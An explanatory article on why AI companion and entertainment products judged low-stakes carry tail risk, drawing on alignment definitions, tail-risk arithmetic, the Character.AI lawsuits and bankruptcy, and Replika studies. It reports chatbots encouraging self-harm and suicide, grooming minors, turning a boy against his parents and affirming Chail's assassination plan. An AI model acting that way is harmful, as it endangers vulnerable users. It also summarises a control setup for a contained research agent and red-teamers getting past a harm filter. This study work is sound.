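# How AI deployments judged low-stakes turn out to carry high tail risk

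## What a low-stakes deployment is, and why entertainment, companionship and creative products were called one

An AI deployment is the use of a model in a particular product, with its own users and its own limits on what the model can do. The same language model can run behind a tax assistant, a customer helpline and a storytelling game, and developers test most carefully where a wrong output would do the most harm. A deployment is *low-stakes* if no single output or small group of outputs matters much, so that only the model's average behaviour does. When chatbots and image generators reached the mass market in 2022 and 2023, entertainment, companionship and creative writing looked like obvious examples. Several such products later produced, on rare occasions, sexual abuse imagery, dangerous instructions, or messages that bereaved families blame for a death.

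Noam Shazeer argued plainly for launching such products quickly. Shazeer helped invent the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI with his colleague Daniel De Freitas. On its site, people create and talk with chatbots that play characters, from Socrates to video game figures. In Shazeer and Wang's *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (2023), an interview that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published that September, Shazeer compared two products a start-up might build with the same technology. He said an AI doctor would be slow to launch because its makers would have to be very careful about false information. An AI friend could launch quickly: "It's just entertainment, it makes things up. That's a feature." When the interviewer, Sarah Wang, mentioned self-driving cars as a product with a different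 standard, Shazeer asked what standard anyone holds a comic book to.

He had been saying much the same since April. In *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023), an episode of the No Priors podcast, he said he rather liked hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with full confidence, and called them a feature. Character.AI's site also displayed a reminder to users at the top of the screen, according to Fortune (2023): "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!"

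### The reasoning behind the label

The idea had circulated since ChatGPT's first weeks. In December 2022 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that language models learn to produce plausible text but have no source of truth to learn from. They argued that the models could still be useful for tasks where the user can easily check the answer, such as finding a bug in a program, tasks where the training data contain a hidden source of truth, such as translation, and tasks where "truth is irrelevant", such as writing fiction. They also discussed AI Dungeon, a game in which a language model continues the player's story.

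Narayanan and Kapoor attached two cautions that later versions of the argument tend to drop. They warned that racist, sexist and biased outputs remained a problem for every generative model, including those used for entertainment. They also thought it far from obvious that people would soon use a chatbot as an everyday conversation partner. That doubt soon looked wrong. By the following April, Shazeer had told the No Priors podcast that people who sent a message on Character.AI on a given day spent about two hours there. But the doubt does mean that they counted jokes, stories and pictures, and not companionship, among the tasks where truth doesn't matter.

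The a16z essay *Using Generative AI to Unlock Probabilistic Products* (Acharya, 2023) sorted products by how they are affected when a generative model gives different answers to the same request. Tax calculations, financial projections and driving directions cannot tolerate this variation. Summaries and computer code can, as long as the gist is accurate and the code runs. Image generators benefit from it, since their appeal lies in the range of pictures they return. Acharya put AI companions in the same group as image generators, arguing that a companion's whole value is its human-like unpredictability.

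A16z had a financial stake in the answer, since it was among the investors who had recently put $150 million into Character.AI, as the hosts of No Priors mention (one of them had invested as well). The scheme is still a sensible guide to where a language model will make a good product and where an ordinary calculator would do better. But it measures only how variation affects the product's appeal, not how one very bad output affects the person who receives it.

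Milder forms of the argument have lasted. The columnist Parmy Olson wrote that generative AI was taking hold in marketing, gaming and entertainment, where hallucinations can be an advantage and there is "less risk in getting things wrong". Willison (2025) quoted Narayanan's advice about using AI at work, including that there are "many uses where errors don't matter", such as suggesting or critiquing ideas. Narayanan was talking about people who have picked a task in advance, and warned that those who turn to AI whenever they feel like it are unlikely to think through the risks. Narayanan recommended settling on specific uses with known benefits and risks.

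### What the reasoning gets right

Much of this is correct. The events in a detective story don't have to be true. A story generator that always returned the most probable plot would be worthless, so variety is part of what people pay for. Users of creative tools also usually filter the output themselves, so an illustrator who asks for ten pictures and dislikes nine has lost only a minute.

The contrast with the doctor also partly holds. A wrong dose causes harm because a patient believes it and takes it. When nobody needs to believe the output, an error can't cause harm in this way, or is at least less likely to.

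Google researchers, including Shazeer and De Freitas, had already written a precise version of this allowance into a test. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes the chatbot the pair worked on before they left Google. One of the paper's scores, groundedness, is the share of the model's claims about the outside world that authoritative sources support. Raters excluded claims the model made as an improvised persona. For example, "I baked three cakes last week" needed no source, but a statement about when Julius Caesar was born did. The people who built Character.AI therefore had good grounds for thinking that an invented character may invent things, but how much else that allowance covers is an open question.

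### A stricter definition

In research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, *low-stakes* has a narrower meaning. In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a low-stakes situation as one in which people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. They care only about its average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, its developers can notice and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

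Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate the definition with two quantities. The first, ρ (rho), is an upper limit on the harm from any single decision, measured as the largest possible difference in value between two choices at that moment. The second, k, is the delay before retraining, measured as the number of decisions made before the developers can train the system on a given mistake. Their product, ρk, is the most damage the system can do before a correction arrives. The deployment is low-stakes when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

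Suppose the worst limerick a limerick generator can produce wastes a minute of somebody's time, so ρ is one minute. Its developers retrain it after every 100,000 limericks, so k is 100,000. Between two rounds of training it can waste at most 100,000 minutes, which is little if it will amuse people for a billion minutes over its lifetime. The deployment is low-stakes in the full sense, and its developers can reasonably learn from complaints.

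The product ρk has to be small because it determines how much value a system may lose while learning from its mistakes. Given a perfect training objective, a system that keeps learning can stay within some fixed multiple of ρk√T of an ideal system's total value, where T is the number of decisions it makes. This is a theorem for simpler learning problems, and Christiano offered it as a reasonable expectation for neural networks. With a hundred times as many decisions, the bound on the total shortfall is only ten times as large, so the bound on the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. Good decisions later outweigh the bad ones early on, but this helps only if the early harm was tolerable. If a single decision can destroy more value than the deployment will ever produce, the bound still holds but doesn't show that the deployment is safe.

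Because k counts decisions rather than days, a product becomes higher-stakes as it becomes more popular. If each conversation is one decision, a chatbot that holds a thousand conversations a day and is retrained once a month has a k of about 30,000. At a million conversations a day, the same model has a k of 30 million. Retraining more often lowers k, but never below one, so ρk can never be smaller than ρ. If one conversation can contribute to a death, no retraining schedule will make the product low-stakes.

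The label therefore needs an argument based on the limits of the deployment. Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, make such an argument for a slightly superhuman AI agent doing research inside an AI company, a case that few people would call low-stakes from its description. One copy answers developers' questions and cannot run any code, while the company logs and monitors the exchanges. Another works for a fixed period, such as twelve hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. Questions that depend on value judgements are not allowed. The group calls the low-stakes claim plausible with these limits, assuming the security holds, but still lists persuasion as a way the question-answering copy could affect the world.

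A companion chatbot affects the world mainly through persuasion, and hardly any of those limits apply to it. Its users are the general public, they may stay for hours, and its selling point is that it will talk about anything. By Christiano's test, the research agent fits the low-stakes label better than the chatbot does.

### Tolerating falsehood and tolerating harm

Some outputs are unacceptable even from a product where any amount of falsehood is acceptable, and a notice that everything is made up does not prevent the harm they do. Instructions for making a poison are harmful because they are accurate. A character who urges a despairing user to give up can do harm without making any factual claim. A sexual image of a real child is harmful even when everyone who sees it knows that a computer made it.

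The Google paper scored quality and safety separately. Thoppilan and colleagues measured the quality of a reply as the average of three ratings: whether it made sense, whether it was specific to the conversation, and whether it was interesting. They added a safety score because a model with high marks for quality "can be unsafe for users". The unsafe content it covers includes encouragement of self-harm, explicit sexual descriptions, instructions for harmful activities, and medical advice. The allowance for improvised personas was part of the groundedness score, not the safety score. Larger models held better conversations, but safety barely improved with size until the team trained for it specifically.

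They acknowledged that the safety score had improved only on average, and they left the "long tail" of inappropriate responses to future work. Most of the people they asked to provoke the chatbot found its common faults but missed rarer ones that might have severe consequences. The score also didn't account for slow harms, such as a user developing a dependency. Two of the people who listed these problems launched a companion product later the same year.

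Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that Google executives repeatedly turned down requests from De Freitas and Shazeer to open the chatbot to outsiders, at least once because it fell short of company standards for safety and fairness. A spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that is safe for people to use every day. Shazeer told his and Wang's audience that the reason was "brand risk", which he said stops large companies from launching anything fun. Fox Business partly supports this, reporting that executives also feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising. The refusal is therefore poor evidence that Google foresaw harm to users, but it does show that well-informed people disagreed at the time about whether a chatbot built for banter was safe to release.

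The distinction between the doctor and the friend also depends on users respecting it, and Shazeer knew that they did not. In April, five months before he drew the contrast, he told the No Priors podcast that many people used Character.AI because they were lonely or troubled and had no one else to talk to, and that somebody would post that a video game character was now their therapist. He was pleased about the emotional uses, and the company's policy was to release the product and let users decide what it was for. The hosts had introduced it approvingly as a place to work through a life decision with a therapist bot.

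The schemes that sort products by kind assume that each product does one kind of thing. Acharya partly saw the problem. The essay imagines a tax assistant with three parts: a chatty interface that benefits from variation, a summariser that tolerates it, and a conventional calculator for the sums. A companion product isn't divided this way, because the model that writes the jokes also writes the reply when the user mentions chest pain or a wish to die. An output is *reachable* if a deployment's actual users could receive it, whatever the product is for. Medical advice is reachable on a site for imaginary friends. Pennsylvania has since sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots engaged in the unlawful practice of medicine. The company declined to comment on the suit but still made the comic-book defence, telling The Media Brain, in *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, that its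 users' characters are fictional, exist for entertainment and roleplay, and carry prominent disclaimers in every chat.

The comparison with a comic book leaves out what was new about the product. A chatbot writes new text for each reader in response to whatever that reader has just confided, and usually nobody else sees it first. With a comic, an editor can read every page before it goes to the printer, and all readers get the same pages, so the publisher knows how bad the worst one is. Shazeer told No Priors that people were attracted to characters who responded to them, because they had only ever been able to watch the characters they followed.

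### Rare outputs in large numbers

Since no editor reads the pages, it matters how many there are. Let ε (epsilon) be the chance that one conversation contains a given kind of bad output, and let n be the number of conversations. The expected number of bad outputs is n multiplied by ε. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the calculation for a model with a million queries a day. If ε is one in a million, then

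nε = 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,

and the developer should expect one harmful output every day.

If a deployment averages one bad output a day and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about 63 per cent. (Angell and colleagues write as if this chance and the expected number were roughly equal, which holds only when nε is well below one.) The other 37 per cent of days have none, so a single day without a bad output is weak evidence that the risk is low. Over a week the chance of no bad output is below one in a thousand, and over a year the expected total is 365.

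According to Wang, people had sent more than 20 billion messages on Character.AI by September 2023. If one reply in a million was seriously harmful, there would have been about 20,000 harmful replies, and even a rate of one in a hundred million would have produced 200. These rates are hypothetical. Estimating the true rate takes special methods, because an ordinary test is too small and would probably miss such a rare output. The LaMDA team collected about 8,000 conversations for its safety work, and a sample of that size has less than a one per cent chance of including an output that occurs once in a million conversations. Testers who try to provoke failures will find more of them, but their results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter the same failures.

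Two hypothetical story apps each have a million conversations a day. In both, one story in a hundred is dull, and users give the average story 8 out of 10. The only difference is that in one conversation a day, the second app talks a child through something lethal. In this example, that conversation gets a rating of zero and does ten million units of harm, while a dull story does one.

| | First app | Second app |
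|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 10 | 8.000000 | 7.999992 |
| Daily harm from dull stories | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Daily harm from the worst conversation | none beyond dullness | 10,000,000 |
| Share of all harm that comes from one conversation | almost none | 99.9% |

Nobody watching the ratings could tell these apps apart. They have practically the same *average-case* behaviour (how good their outputs are on the whole) but very different *worst-case* behaviour (how bad their worst outputs are). The second app carries *tail risk*, which is expected harm that comes from rare, very bad outputs and hardly shows in an average. The ten million is arbitrary, and many people would reject any exchange rate between boring stories and a child's life. They would call the lethal conversation *intolerable*, meaning that no amount of good performance elsewhere makes up for it.

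One experiment comes close to this comparison. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the research group Redwood Research took a language model that continued short pieces of fan fiction, and treated any sentence that injured a character as a catastrophe. They trained a second model to detect such sentences and filter them out. When people compared the model's filtered and unfiltered writing, they preferred the final filtered version 49.4 per cent of the time, so they saw practically no difference in quality. The worst cases, however, differed greatly. Human labellers had marked 2,447 of roughly 100,000 test snippets as injurious, and the filter missed only two of those.

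That result was easy to achieve only because discarding sentences did no harm in this setting, and the filter also discarded about a quarter of the harmless ones. The result was also limited to ordinary stories, since contractors who attacked the final filter with a purpose-built tool still got an injury past it in 26 minutes on average. But the experiment separates the two measurements in a product that only writes fiction. Ziegler and colleagues define a high-stakes setting as one with both a measure of average performance and some catastrophic failure to avoid, and a story generator can meet that definition.

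Averages can also hide differences between models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied answers that run extremely long or get stuck repeating themselves. These answers hurt nobody, but like more harmful tail failures, they are rare under ordinary prompts and do not show up in average-case evaluation. When they occur, they waste a disproportionate amount of computing power. The group found that the estimated probability of such answers varied substantially between models, and suggests that developers compare candidate models by tail risk.

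Angell and colleagues made such a comparison for harmful replies. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any trick to get round the safety training. When each model gave one reply per request, always choosing its most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to five requests (1.6 per cent), and Phi-4 to three. The researchers then drew 10,000 replies to every request, this time with chance playing a part in the choice of words. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of the requests, Qwen to 63.9 per cent and Phi-4 to 27.1 per cent. The single replies had therefore revealed little about the risk over many replies, or about how far Phi-4 differed from the other two. Because the requests were openly harmful, the figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user of a story app would meet a bad reply.

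## Character.AI: companion characters launched as entertainment

Character.AI opened to the public on 16 September 2022. Users could talk to a ready-made character or write their own, and they could take the conversation in any direction. Milne explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a summary of the main lawsuit, that the company programmed the characters to write the way people do on messaging apps. The company's help pages told users that "Characters are good at pretending to be real".

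The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a state lawsuit against the company, mentions characters from the children's programmes Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street, and others that call themselves psychologists, therapists and doctors. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the site also has imitation celebrities and romantic partners, and that some people go there for company. Character.AI was therefore a companion chatbot (one built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support) as well as a game.

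Character.AI always called its product entertainment. In October 2026 it was still describing itself to a bankruptcy court as an "entertainment platform", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

By late 2025 Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, a figure Kentucky took from a statistics website. Shazeer's figure of two hours a day covered only people who had sent a message that day, not all monthly users. Many users were children. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, says "tens of thousands" of people in the state log on, thousands of them under 18, according to the local radio station WKMS (2026).

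### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. On 22 October that year, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI (legally Character Technologies) and its two founders, along with Google and its parent company, Alphabet. It was the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a summary from the plaintiff's side.

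According to Michigan Public (2024), Garcia alleged that a chatbot based on a "Game of Thrones" character drew her son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship and encouraged him to take his own life. Tech Policy Press reported that she also accused the company of targeting children and failing to take reasonable care of them. According to Garcia, Setzer's mental health began to decline shortly after he downloaded the app. That timing fits the claim that the app harmed him, but a boy who is becoming depressed for other reasons may also use a chatbot more and more, and a trial would have had to distinguish between these explanations.

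Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that her son spent his last months "being manipulated and sexually groomed" by chatbots designed to gain his trust. If she is right, the harm built up over many conversations, and a filter that judged each message separately could have missed much of it. The LaMDA team had left such gradual harms out of its safety score.

Counting such failures by user also makes more sense than counting them by conversation. If one user in a million formed a relationship as destructive as the one Garcia describes, a service with 20 million users would have 20 such people. The rate is hypothetical, but a survey of typical users would reveal little about harm this rare.

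The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a docket review published by an app maker, they argued that the First Amendment's free speech protections barred every claim and that the app was not a product under product liability law. Google added that it had not made or distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not make Google an accomplice.

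On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward, including wrongful death, negligence and deceptive trade practices. At that stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law could offer a remedy. Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, and dropped Alphabet from the case. The founders could argue again later that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

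Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output is speech. The free-speech group FIRE argues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that her analysis was cursory and that courts have for decades rejected similar claims against other media on First Amendment grounds.

This argument is a legal version of Shazeer's comic-book comparison, and it has the same weakness, which is that nobody at Character.AI chose the words Setzer read. That weakness doesn't settle the matter in Garcia's favour, because a reader's right to receive speech might not depend on how the words were produced. Conway left that question for later.

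Her ruling on product liability treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions" within it, which is narrower than many summaries suggest. Her examples were the alleged lack of age verification and of tools for reporting problems. This distinction fits how such a service works, because a company can't read every reply before a user does, but it can decide who gets an account, how long a child may stay, and what happens after someone reports a character.

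A Character.AI spokesperson said the company would keep fighting the lawsuit and already had measures to prevent "conversations about self-harm", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). Google strongly disagreed with the decision and said the two companies were "entirely separate". By then, Google had rehired both of Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology.

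The case never went to trial. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, and the court closed the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties had 90 days to finish the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Garcia's side dismissed the case with prejudice on 15 October, so they can't bring the same claims again. The settlement terms are not on the docket.

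No court decided whether the app contributed to Setzer's death, whether it was defective, or whether a chatbot's output is speech. According to Moen, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of 25 October 2026.

### The other families

Two parents in Texas sued on behalf of their children in December 2024, using Garcia's lawyers. Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta sued in Colorado in September 2025, and another family sued in New York. In January 2026, KEYT reported that the defendants had settled Garcia's case and four cases from these three states.

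The New York plaintiff described her agreement as part of a "global settlement" with numerous claimants. A California probate court approved it in July 2026, and a referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October, the day before the company filed for bankruptcy. Moen found that three of these other family suits, like Garcia's, had been dismissed with prejudice that month.

The families also allege harms other than suicide. Doe (2025), a parent who testified to the Senate under a pseudonym, said that Character.AI's chatbots had exposed a son to sexual exploitation and emotional abuse for months. The chatbots reportedly encouraged the boy to injure himself, blamed his parents and persuaded him not to seek help. The family had set screen time limits, used parental controls and kept him off social media. No court tested this account either, but if it is accurate, precautions designed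 for older kinds of website did little to protect the boy from a chatbot that could argue against his parents without their knowledge.

By December 2024, according to Michigan Public, the company had responded to the first lawsuit by adding a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention hotline when self-harm came up. It also said it had done more to keep suggestive content away from teenagers.

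### Kentucky's lawsuit

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after Garcia's settlement notice. It was the first lawsuit by a US state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). In a consumer protection suit, a state can challenge how a company designed and sold its product without proving what caused a particular death.

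Coleman's case relies partly on what the founders knew. The complaint cites their LaMDA paper from early 2022 and alleges that they launched Character.AI that September without finishing the safety work the paper had left for the future. The paper is good evidence that they knew about rare, severe failures, but it doesn't show how often Character.AI's own models failed or what precautions the company took in the seven months between the paper and the launch.

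Another part of the complaint's argument gets the order of events wrong. The complaint describes the public row in June 2022, when a Google engineer declared that LaMDA was sentient, and Google's later decision not to release it. It then claims that the founders left Google "despite that knowledge" and started their company, but it also dates the company to 2021. The founders could have learnt from the row before they launched the product, but not before they left Google.

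In January the state blacked out many of its specific allegations, but Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October. Horwitz (2026) described it for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. According to the state, one chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and advised them to starve themselves, and another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-injury to go further. In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a character had mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to kill themselves.

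It isn't clear how these chats came about. A user can deliberately lead a role-play towards cruelty, and a short extract would not show that. The state alleges that at least some of the users were children, but does not give every user's age. The company did not immediately respond to Reuters, but has said that it prioritises users' safety.

Kentucky alleges that all three exchanges took place in 2025, after the first lawsuits and after the company had added its hotline pop-up. If the transcripts are genuine, ordinary users could still get the kind of replies that the company said it was working to prevent.

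The examples don't show how common such replies were, and Horwitz reports no internal figures on their frequency. Even a full count of help centre complaints would give only a minimum, because many people who receive a cruel message from a chatbot will believe it or close the app, and never complain.

### What testing the platform can show

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, tested the characters and published a risk assessment of Character.AI in April 2025. The Kentucky Attorney General relies on it for the claims that the chatbots make unwanted sexual advances, engage in sexual role-play, and encourage or trivialise drug abuse, self-harm and violence. A single clear example is enough to show that the chatbots can produce a given output, but not how often users receive it.

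In October 2026, Oberoi, a reporter for Android Authority, tried and failed to reproduce the behaviour that Kentucky described. The crisis tools that the company had added since the chats in question may be working, but one person's failure to find a rare output is weak evidence that it no longer occurs.

Suppose a reporter holds 100 conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong. The chance that the reporter sees no failure at all is

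(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99,

or 99 per cent. If 20 million users had just one conversation a month each, the same failure rate would produce about 2,000 bad conversations every month. Turned round, 100 clean conversations rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. And this assumes that the reporter behaves like the users most at risk, which an adult with a deadline probably doesn't.

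Old test results also go out of date, because the company changed the models behind the characters. To save money, it stopped developing its own large models and instead further trained open-weight ones, which their makers publish for anyone to use. Colin Adams, its chief executive, described the switch in a court declaration that Bot Mutiny quotes at second hand. The characters kept their names, but a failure rate measured on the old models would not automatically apply to the new ones.

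### The ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would remove open-ended chat for everyone under 18, effective 24 November. This went much further than adding another filter, because the company gave up on making open-ended chat safe enough for children. Removing it can also cause distress, as later cases show.

Minors could still use other parts of the site, including Stories, a new feature in which they set up a scenario and AI characters act it out. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that these stories include explicit relationships and violence. The state also alleges that children can easily get back into open-ended chat with a false date of birth or other workarounds, although the company says it checks ages.

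The ban leaves the model's behaviour unchanged and restricts only who receives its replies, so how much it reduces the risk depends almost entirely on those age checks. If most children are honest about their age or the checks catch them, the reduction is large. If the children who depend most on their characters are also the most determined to get around the checks, the reduction will be smaller than the number of closed accounts suggests. Adults kept open-ended chat, including any who were suicidal.

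The argument for calling a product low-stakes assumes that developers can notice and correct a serious failure before much harm builds up. The ban took effect 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother sued. Even at one conversation per user per month, which is surely far too low, 20 million users would have had 260 million conversations in those 13 months. The company made smaller changes in the meantime, but if Kentucky's examples are genuine, those changes were not enough.

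### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or finds a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind the platform down if it received no suitable bid. It told the court that high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators meant it could not bring in enough cash.

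Running Character.AI's models cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to figures from Adams' declaration that 404 Media published and Bot Mutiny repeats. Revenue from all sources, including advertising, peaked at $5.3 million a month. Most of 2024 had passed before Garcia sued, so the accounts don't support blaming the lawsuits for the company's failure. By August 2026, after deep cuts, the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

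Character.AI said that legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). The settlement terms are secret, so it is hard to say how much the harm to users cost the company. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that rare, severe failures will ruin a company that tolerates them.

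Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general told the court that Character.AI's new restrictions on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a buyer would also receive private conversations about users' mental health and relationships.

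The states had asked for nine conditions on any sale. The company's standard sale contract included none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). Later in November, the court ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale, according to Cedar News' *Bankruptcy court appoints privacy watchdog to review proposed Character.AI sale* (2026).

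On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won its bankruptcy auction. The winning bid for the brand, apps and AI models was worth just over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Octave Fund I, a venture fund, set up the buyer in November 2026.

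Disney will pay a further $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and certain of the company's legal claims. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney's characters, complaining that some of the site's chatbots were "sexually exploitive" and dangerous to children.

Adult users will keep their characters and chat histories, but no account belonging to a user under 18 will pass to the buyer, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). This protects the data of users the company has identified as children, but the account of a child who gave a false age would presumably be transferred with the adults' accounts. The company says the new owner is committed to its safety standards. The court must still approve both deals and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

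## Replika and Meta's "Big sis Billie": companions used by adults

Replika has been in the major app stores since November 2017, five years longer than Character.AI. Each user gets an AI companion, and paying subscribers can choose whether it is a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Its maker, Luka, markets it as "the AI companion who cares". About half of Replika's 2.5 million active users are in a romantic relationship with it, according to De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. (Julian De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, is not the Daniel De Freitas who co-founded Character.AI.)

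### Benefits for the average user

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. The students were lonelier than most, but felt that Replika gave them a lot of support. Thirty (about 3 per cent) credited the app with stopping them from attempting suicide, according to PsyPost's *Can AI offer hope for loneliness and suicide mitigation among students*. De Freitas and Castelo's group describes the finding more cautiously, as a reduction in suicidal thoughts. Some students complained that they had become dependent on the app or that its content made them uncomfortable.

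If even a few of the thirty are right, Replika saved lives, and an average satisfaction score would hide that benefit just as it hides rare harms. But the survey had no comparison group of similar students who didn't use the app. It also couldn't count any deaths that Replika may have contributed to, because only living users could respond.

Experiments can provide the missing comparison group. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues built a companion, Jessie, on OpenAI's models and measured people's loneliness before and after they talked to it. In one experiment, 15 minutes with Jessie lowered average loneliness from 33.5 to 26.8 on a 100-point scale. That is a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary), which psychologists would call a small effect. Talking to another person did about as much, watching YouTube made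 no clear difference, and people who sat doing nothing became lonelier. The chatbot group had only 54 people and the human group 46, after the team excluded about half of its 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks. Most of those excluded had failed the same question, and the results held when the team included them.

In a larger experiment, 314 people completed a week of daily 15-minute sessions. They were about six points less lonely after a session than before it. But loneliness also fell gradually over the week among people who only filled in a daily questionnaire. The experiment is good evidence that people feel less lonely right after a chat, but much weaker evidence that they become less lonely from one week to the next.

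The team also tested why the chats helped by giving the same model three sets of instructions. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1. A bot that helped only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar made no difference. The 1,381 participants felt more "heard" by the companion than by the assistant (71 out of 100 against 25), and the team used a statistical analysis to attribute most of the companion's advantage to that feeling.

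These results are all self-reports, given minutes after talking to a friendly chatbot in a study that was plainly about loneliness, so some participants may have said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. A further experiment that measured loneliness only after the chat, which made its purpose harder to guess, still found the benefit.

Longer trials have been less encouraging. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, they found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. Replika may still have had a smaller effect than the trial could detect. With fewer than 80 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only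 effects of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more, about twice the effect found for Jessie.

UBC's *Texting a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised study of 296 first-term university students. Each spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by around nine per cent among those who texted a person, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, while the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that participants had briefly met their human partners face to face beforehand, which may have inflated the benefit of texting a person. That meeting doesn't explain why the chatbot did no better than the journal.

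*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots heavily at the start tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. The links were weak, and nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Chatbots may draw people away from their friends, but people who are already unhappy and isolated may also turn to chatbots.

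On this evidence, a companion chatbot gives the average user a small short-term lift, and nobody has shown that it lasts. But none of the studies could have measured a very rare harm. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, for example, only 78 people in the Replika group finished.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer approached Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow with the safety catch off, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) reviews Chail's conversations with a Replika companion he had named Sarai.

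Chail joined Replika on 2 December and told his chatbot, Sarai, three days later that he was an assassin. On 13 December he asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, and it said no. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that he could. On Christmas Eve he told it that he would die the next day. It answered that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

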